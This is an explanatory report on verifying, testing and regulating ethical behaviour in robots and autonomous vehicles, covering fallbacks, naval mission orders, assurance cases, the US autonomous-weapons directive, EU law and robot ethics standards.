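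Each fallback relies on its own assumptions about the environment, and it must not depend on the part whose failure triggered it. Slowing to half speed helps little if the robot still steers by a frozen camera image. Ordinary operation provides little evidence about a fallback that runs only twice a year, so engineers have to trigger it deliberately. Showing that it fails no more than once in 1,000 runs again takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

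### Orders for vehicles that lose contact

Handing control to a person is hardest when that person is out of reach, a common problem for unmanned vehicles at sea. The Naval Postgraduate School has worked on this problem since the 1990s. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020), a joint project with the arms manufacturer Raytheon, proposes that commanders write their decisions into the mission orders before the vehicle leaves.

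The orders divide a mission into goals. Each goal ends in success, failure or an exception, such as an actual or imminent breach of an ethical constraint, and the orders specify what the vehicle does next in each case. The researchers chose this simple structure after working with two underwater vehicles. The first, Phoenix, decided what to do by logical inference, and they concluded that they could not in general prove its missions correct. Its successor, Aries, used a finite set of steps, and they proved that its missions were correctly programmed by checking every possible outcome. A mission with eight phases and no loops has at most 3⁸ = 6,561 sequences of outcomes, which a computer can check quickly.

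Brutzman and colleagues check the orders for logical coherence by translating them into an ontology, a formal vocabulary of missions, goals, constraints and vehicle features, with statements about how they relate. Software can then search for contradictions and missing prerequisites, such as a goal that needs a loudspeaker when the vehicle has none. The last step before use is to run the mission in a simulator that models how the vehicle moves.

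### Following a lifeboat

In one of the project's four scenarios, a ship sends a vehicle over the horizon to find a drifting lifeboat with several people aboard. The vehicle travels to the lifeboat, tracks it, serves as a beacon and radio link, and returns once another vessel relieves it. A supervisor on the ship monitors the mission and coordinates the rescue.

Suppose the vehicle reaches the lifeboat and then loses contact with the ship. In the project's general description of mission orders, an exception leads to a phase where the vehicle holds or waits for instructions. That would be a bad fallback here, because no instructions can arrive and the lifeboat would drift away from a vehicle that held its position. Brutzman and colleagues say the supervisor must give guidance in advance on the vehicle's default behavior. The obvious default is to keep following the lifeboat while trying to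 restore contact.

The scenario also allows for low fuel, which can make the choice harder. Suppose the vehicle has 40 per cent of its fuel left, uses 1 per cent an hour and needs 20 per cent to get home. If help is 30 hours away, the vehicle can stay for 20 hours and still get home, but the lifeboat will then have no beacon for the last ten. If the vehicle stays longer, it can keep the beacon going until help arrives, though it may then need rescuing too. Brutzman and colleagues include a "graceful-degradation response" to low fuel, in which the vehicle gives up functions in stages. Somebody still has to decide whether returning home is one of those functions.

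Tracking also introduces a loop, because the vehicle repeats the same steps until something stops it. The researchers therefore require every loop to have conditions that end it, such as a maximum number of repetitions, a deadline, low power, damage or an order from a person. In this mission, a 48-hour deadline could mean abandoning people at sea, so the commander ought to choose the deadline.

The project validated less than its conclusions suggest. The researchers report running a simulated eight-phase mission called Sailor Overboard, in which a vehicle close to the ship helps recover someone who has fallen into the sea. A person supplied the outcome of each phase, and the program selected the next one. They also set up all four missions in the simulator, but they write that the complete method still needs to be demonstrated on all of them, and they recommend field experiments and automatic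 tests of every sequence of choices. Their evidence supports a way to write clear and consistent orders, but it doesn't show that a vehicle can find a lifeboat in heavy seas or distinguish one from wreckage.

### Opponents at sea

In another of the project's scenarios, an opponent makes a hospital ship appear to emit a warship's radar or radio signals. A group of armed vehicles that reacts directly to the signals attacks the ship, which is a war crime. Under the ethical orders, a vehicle must first classify the ship as friend, foe, neutral or unknown, and a person must confirm the classification and authorise lethal force. The vehicle therefore holds its fire, reports the threat and searches for the real enemy.

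Brutzman and colleagues use decision charts to compare these two responses to a trick they chose themselves. The charts show that the orders prevent this mistake if the person isn't fooled by the same signals, but not what an opponent could do if he knew the orders and adapted. For example, he could jam the radio so that permission to use force never arrives, then attack. The project's proposed scale for qualifying vehicles reflects this difference by putting missions against a deceptive opponent at the highest of four levels and rescues close to the ship at the lowest.

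The lifeboat scenario has no opponent, but one could exploit the vehicle's orders in several ways. For example, an opponent could imitate the lifeboat's beacon to lead the vehicle away, or send it home by telling it that another ship has taken over. The researchers recommend digital signatures and encryption for all orders. These would defeat the false message unless the opponent had stolen a key, but they would not help against a false beacon. The researchers also recommend red-team tests of the secure communications, in which people play the opponent.

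A signature also cannot show that an order is missing. If order 7 cancels order 6 and the opponent jams order 7, the vehicle is left with an order that is genuine but out of date. Brutzman and colleagues suggest that ships and vehicles keep a shared record of every message, which would expose such gaps, but they leave building one to future work. If orders were numbered, the vehicle would detect the gap when order 8 arrived. If the opponent jammed every message after order 6, the vehicle would never detect the gap, so its orders must also specify how long it may act on the last message it received and what to do after that.

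## Assurance arguments, standards and law

The designers of the hole robot now have a consistent set of rules, a proof about its governor, test records and a fallback for when its sensors fail. Somebody still has to combine this evidence into an argument about the whole robot, which a regulator or senior official must accept or reject.

### An assurance case for the hole robot

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in stated conditions. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which advises people who test military robots, recommends starting with one main claim and breaking it into subclaims until each is specific enough for evidence to support. The engineers then explain why the evidence supports each subclaim. They also list and try to answer "defeaters",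 which are doubts that would undermine the argument.

The main claim for the hole robot might be that when a person is about to fall and the robot has a safe path to her, it does what the agreed rules require in at least 999 out of 1,000 dangerous approaches. The claim would apply only under these conditions:

- the site is lit, and visitors come one at a time;
- nobody walks faster than 1.5 metres a second;
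- a surveyor checks the position of the hole every morning;
- visitors leave lamps and lasers at the gate, and only the site's engineers can touch the robot.

The claim then needs five subclaims:

| Subclaim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| **Rules:** they do not conflict, and the people affected accept them | Conflict check on the whole set, and a record of what the stakeholders decided |
| **Decisions:** given its beliefs, the governor always picks an action that the rules prefer | Proof about the program that runs on the robot |
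| **Sensing:** the robot detects the danger in time | Staged approaches and injected faults |
| **Fallback:** when something fails, the robot switches to the best response it can still carry out | Check of every combination of broken parts, and failures triggered on purpose |
| **Integrity:** the program and settings are the ones the engineers checked | Digital signatures, control of the keys, and attacks by invited testers |

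The subclaims on rules and decisions concern the ethics of the robot's choices. Any robot that works near people needs good sensing, a fallback and protection from tampering, whether or not it has ethical rules.

The subclaims must also support the main claim when combined. Suppose sensing, the fallback and tampering each cause a failure in up to one dangerous approach in 1,000. Each is within the limit of one in 1,000, but together they could cause up to three. The designers therefore have to divide the permitted failures, for example into 5 in 10,000 for sensing, 3 for the fallback and 2 for tampering. Supporting the sensing figure then takes about 6,000 failure-free approaches instead of 3,000, and trials cannot support the tampering figure at all.

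Now suppose a reviewer learns that the engineers wiped the sensors before every staged approach. On site, dust settles on the camera and the range sensor, and on one approach in five it blinds both. Both sensors then report an empty path. Because their readings agree, the monitor raises no alarm and the fallback never starts. The robot fails on about 20 per cent of dangerous approaches, which is 200 times the limit, even though its rules are sound, the proof is correct and nobody has tampered with the robot.

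This one doubt defeats the argument because it undermines both the sensing and the fallback subclaims. More trials with clean sensors would not help. The designers could put a mark on the robot's bumper that both sensors must detect before each look, start the fallback whenever either sensor misses it, and repeat the trials with dust. Or they could add a condition that staff wipe the sensors before each visit, but the argument would then hold only for sites where staff do so.

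The Department of Defense guidebook warns that assurance cases take a lot of time, and that overall confidence in one is hard to calculate when parts of it rest on subjective judgement. The robot's designers may also be poor at finding defeaters, since they would probably have fixed any problem they had thought of. It therefore makes sense for somebody else to look.

### Certifying reactions, rules and principles

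Fisher and colleagues define certification as a check by an independent body that a system complies with regulations, and describe it as a legal rather than a scientific assessment. Their 2020 framework divides an autonomous system into three layers (reactions, rules and principles) so that regulators can consider how to certify each.

The layers correspond to the jobs that people hand over to machines. A driver who presses the brake pedal already leaves the details of braking to the car. A self-driving car must also follow the traffic rules and, if nobody is supervising it, decide when to break one, for example by driving briefly on the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash. For the hole robot, braking at the edge is a reaction, keeping two metres away from someone who has asked for distance is a rule, and putting the prevention of a fall above that request is a principle.

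An assurance case is organised by the reasons for trusting the robot, and the framework by the kind of decision the robot makes. The framework helps decide who should assess what. For example, a brake engineer can judge the stopping distance but has no special authority on whether a rescue justifies ignoring someone's request. The framework is less useful for finding problems like dust or tampering, which can affect any of the three layers. A sensor blinded by dust gives false information to all of them. A regulator could therefore use the layers to assign the work and an assurance case to combine the results.

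Fisher and colleagues do not address what counts as a good decision. Their framework can include evidence that a robot follows its principles, but somebody else has to choose those principles. The law may also restrict that choice. They note that German law at the time did not allow drivers to exceed the speed limit even to save a life, on the grounds that nobody should endanger one person to save another. A car could therefore be proved to always follow the principle "speed if a passenger is dying" and still break the law.

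According to the paper, engineers in 2020 could not turn written standards into formal specifications that software could check, and most standards had little or nothing on autonomy and uncertainty.

### From "ensure" to "sufficient confidence"

US Directive 3000.09 is an unusually explicit attempt to regulate how machines perform against an opponent. It covers weapons with autonomous functions, including those that can select and attack targets without further human input. It does not apply to unarmed vehicles, such as the hole robot and the vehicle that follows a lifeboat.

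Under the current approach, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces put it into use. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including supervised defences that fire only at equipment and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected. The armed vehicles in Brutzman and colleagues' hospital-ship scenario would probably be exempt as semi-autonomous because a person must authorise each attack, but they would still need verification and testing.

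The Department of Defense changed its standard of evidence between the 2012 and 2023 versions of *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. In the 2012 version, testing, training and doctrine "will ensure" that weapons function as anticipated in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries". In the 2023 version, the same measures "will provide sufficient confidence" that weapons do so against adversaries "taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".

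Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, calls "sufficient confidence" a softer requirement than "ensure" in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. His reading of the wording is hard to dispute, because the department no longer promises that the weapon will work and the directive does not define how much confidence is sufficient. The limit on countermeasures, which he does not discuss, narrows the requirement further. He also finds the essence of the review process largely unchanged, and Breaking Defense quotes a description of the 2023 revision as "not a major policy change".

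There is still a good case for the newer wording, because no amount of testing can ensure success. Even 3,000 clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of one in 1,000. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, complex uses often cannot be tested completely before deployment, and many of the worst failures are very rare. A proof also cannot cover an opponent with unlimited powers. If officials had to promise success against every possible countermeasure, they would have to either approve nothing or sign a promise they knew the evidence did not support.

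The Department of Defense also explains in the 2023 glossary that minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, not eliminating the risk by never attacking. Without this explanation, a weapon that never fired would fully meet the requirement, much as a hole robot that never moves does well on passive safety.

The newer wording has a weakness because somebody has to decide which countermeasures are realistic, and an opponent has every reason to choose one that was dismissed. The guidebook warns that adversaries hide their plans and capabilities, and that testers' assumptions about them may not match the real threat. The range of practicable countermeasures can also change quickly. A device that only a well-funded laboratory could build when officials approved the weapon might be cheap a few years later.

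The 2023 directive deals with part of this problem. It requires new approval for a modified version of an approved weapon if the expected countermeasures differ so much that the old approval no longer covers it. Scharre considers this requirement a particularly consequential addition, but it does not clearly cover an unmodified weapon facing a new countermeasure. For that case, the directive requires monitoring to identify when changes in the operational environment call for more tests. A new countermeasure could therefore lead to new tests without a new decision by senior officials.

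The wording is also inconsistent, because the part of the 2023 directive on testing still states the aim as "to ensure" that weapons function against adaptive adversaries, with no limit on countermeasures. Officials could avoid much of the ambiguity by writing the required confidence level and the list of countermeasures into each weapon's assurance case. The directive already assigns one senior official to oversee minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, and Scharre expects this to help settle how reliable a weapon must be. The newer wording would be a more honest standard than the old one if it were backed by such thresholds, but otherwise officials may treat whatever the tests happened to show as "sufficient".

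### Does the directive ask about ethical decisions?

The Department of Defense requires AI in weapons to be consistent with its five AI Ethical Principles: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Staff must use judgement and care and remain responsible, and the department must try to minimise unintended bias. The relevant people must understand how the AI works, developers must test it for defined uses, and people must be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways.

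These principles mostly concern people and engineering, not how a weapon chooses between two harmful options. Before formal development, officials must also verify that the weapon's design and intended use, including how it selects targets, account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. This requirement is the closest the directive comes to the subclaim on decisions. The directive also requires legal reviews, but a lawful attack can still do more harm than another available lawful attack. It does not require evidence that the weapon would choose the less harmful one.

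The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Under the 2012 rules, the waiver could not remove the legal review. The 2023 rules omit this exception, although another paragraph still requires legal reviews of all these weapons.

### What the testers have to do

The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual in force since 9 December 2024, contains more detailed duties. Testers must keep a set of data that developers never receive and that shares no examples with the training or earlier test data. The set must represent real operations, include unfamiliar situations and allow for erroneous inputs. A similar rule would have made Anderson and Anderson's test of GenEth more convincing, because that test reused cases from GenEth's training.

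Tests of whether a system can survive an attack must include several kinds of attack on its AI, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the model's training examples, and evasion, in which an attacker gives the model inputs designed to cause errors. Testers must also support monitoring after the system enters service, including automatic alerts and ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. This evidence would be relevant to the sensing, fallback and integrity subclaims for the hole robot.

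The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, or to generative AI, because test procedures for them are not mature enough. A weapon that uses a language model to plan its actions would still have to satisfy the directive, but the manual would not cover how to test the model.

The manual requires testers to evaluate the five ethical principles and refers them to a separate toolkit for the details. Nine months later, however, the Department of Defense guidebook stated that no clear, established standards existed for testing those principles in autonomous systems. It added that requirements did not describe ethical actions in a testable form.

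The guidebook is advisory. It recommends formal verification for safety and simulated opponents for finding vulnerabilities, but lists neither among its methods for ethical problems, which include assurance cases, runtime assurance and testing after delivery. Leaving out formal verification seems a mistake, at least for systems with explicit rules, since Dennis and colleagues had already applied it to an aircraft's ethical choices.

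In the guidebook's example of an ethical problem, commanders must decide whether to use a system that could save lives in an upcoming operation. The system has not been tested in some of the expected conditions and has already behaved in unintended ways several times. This is a serious question, but it concerns the commanders' decision. Evidence about the system's own choices would help them only if somebody had specified what those choices should be.

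### The revision ordered in 2026

President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 that requires the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego’s office reports that one aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and that the Pentagon had 90 days to make the update, which would end on 3 September. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also gives early September as the deadline.

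Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary in a letter how the department would reduce the risks if a revision compressed testing or limited human judgement over the use of force. The update was still pending on 24 July, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026). Anyone preparing a weapon for review after the September deadline should check which version is in force before relying on the 2023 wording.

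Congress may also change the requirements. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a House committee approved a bill requiring the Pentagon to update the directive, and a Senate panel approved more specific rules. It was uncertain whether the full Congress would pass the Senate rules.

In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its doctrine for choosing targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, says a new chapter describes the prospect of AI initiating actions while people monitor it. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If that changes, designers will need those guidelines before they can write and verify ethical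 requirements for a weapon.

### European law on faults and interference

Makers of civilian robots have different laws to follow. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, a class that covers certain listed uses and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. These systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in these respects throughout their working life. Specifically, the article requires that:

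- the system is as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether they arise inside it or in its environment, including through its interactions with people;
- if it keeps learning in use, its developers eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs distort what it learns next;
- it resists attempts by unauthorised people to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities.

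Where appropriate, the security measures must deal with poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Backup plans are one permitted way to achieve robustness. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the EU had postponed the Act's high-risk duties, including these, to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

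Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires evidence about reliability and security, but not about ethical decisions. A robot that reliably ignored people about to fall into a hole could still be accurate, robust and secure. Other parts of the Act require developers of high-risk systems to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. That duty could prompt them to consider whom the robot might harm, but it does not require them to prove that the robot ranks those harms acceptably.

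The hole robot is also a machine, so its designers would need to consider the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. Where appropriate to the risks, control systems must withstand normal operating stresses and outside influences, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts" by third parties that lead to a hazardous situation. A fault in the control system's hardware or logic must not lead to a hazardous situation. Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption, and the machine must collect evidence of interventions in that software.

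"Reasonably foreseeable" limits which opponents engineers must consider, much as "realistic and practicable" does in the US directive. Somebody with a bright torch near the hole is easy to foresee, but engineers might reasonably disagree about whether their assurance case has to include a thief who steals the manufacturer's signing key.

For machines with some autonomy, the regulation also requires a record of data about safety-related decisions. After an accident at the hole, this record could help investigators find out whether the robot had detected the person. The regulation recognises that working with a machine can cause psychological stress, which is one of the ethical hazards in BS 8611. But it treats stress as something to prevent through design, and does not require evidence about how the robot weighs one person's stress against another person's fall.

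### Standards for industrial, failing and balancing robots

Standards usually contain more technical detail than laws, but many are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. ISO 10218-1:2025 covers the safety of industrial robots. It replaced the 2011 edition, with more explicit requirements for safety functions and new requirements for cybersecurity where an attack could affect safety. Designers of a factory robot could use it to help show that the robot's speed limit or emergency stop works. It does not cover whether the robot makes ethical choices, and it was not written for robots that look after members of the public.

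IEEE 7009, published in 2024, is part of a family of IEEE standards on ethical concerns in technology, but its subject is fail-safe design for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. Evidence that a system can fail safely belongs under the fallback subclaim. For the hole robot, the designers would first have to decide what failing safely means, an ethical choice they cannot get from the standard.

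ISO 25785-1, another safety standard, is planned for industrial mobile robots that must balance actively, including legged ones. Ordinary emergency-stop rules do not suit these robots well, so the standard could give designers common requirements for falls, stops and loss of balance. It is not finished, so designers cannot yet claim to comply with it.

### China's proposed ethics standard

China is considering a compulsory national standard on the ethics of humanoid robots. Its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced a public consultation in December 2026 on whether to draw one up (Global Times, 2026). The proposal is at a very early stage, so manufacturers have no duties under it yet, and its contents may change.

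The proposed standard would require humanoid robots to identify themselves as robots whenever they are switched on. The robots could not encourage users to become emotionally dependent on them, and users could turn off a robot's emotional mode with one touch. A robot would also need the user's confirmation before any intimate physical contact. Other requirements cover privacy, algorithms, fairness and accountability. Each robot would need a tamper-proof identifier, which would establish which robot it was but could not by itself prove that its program was unchanged.

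Of these instruments, the Chinese proposal comes closest to setting ethical rules for a robot's behavior. Some of its rules would be fairly easy to write in a form that software can check, such as "when the user requests intimate contact, do not begin until she confirms". A rule about emotional dependence would be much harder to write this way, because somebody would have to choose a measurable proxy for dependence. The rules reported by Global Times do not cover choices between two harms, and the newspaper does not say what evidence manufacturers would have to provide.

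The contact rule could also repeat a mistake in the first rules for the home robot ALMI, which forbade it to call for help unless the user agreed. A user who has fainted in the bath cannot confirm anything, so if "intimate contact" includes lifting someone out of the bath, a care robot would have to leave her in the water unless the drafters add an exception.
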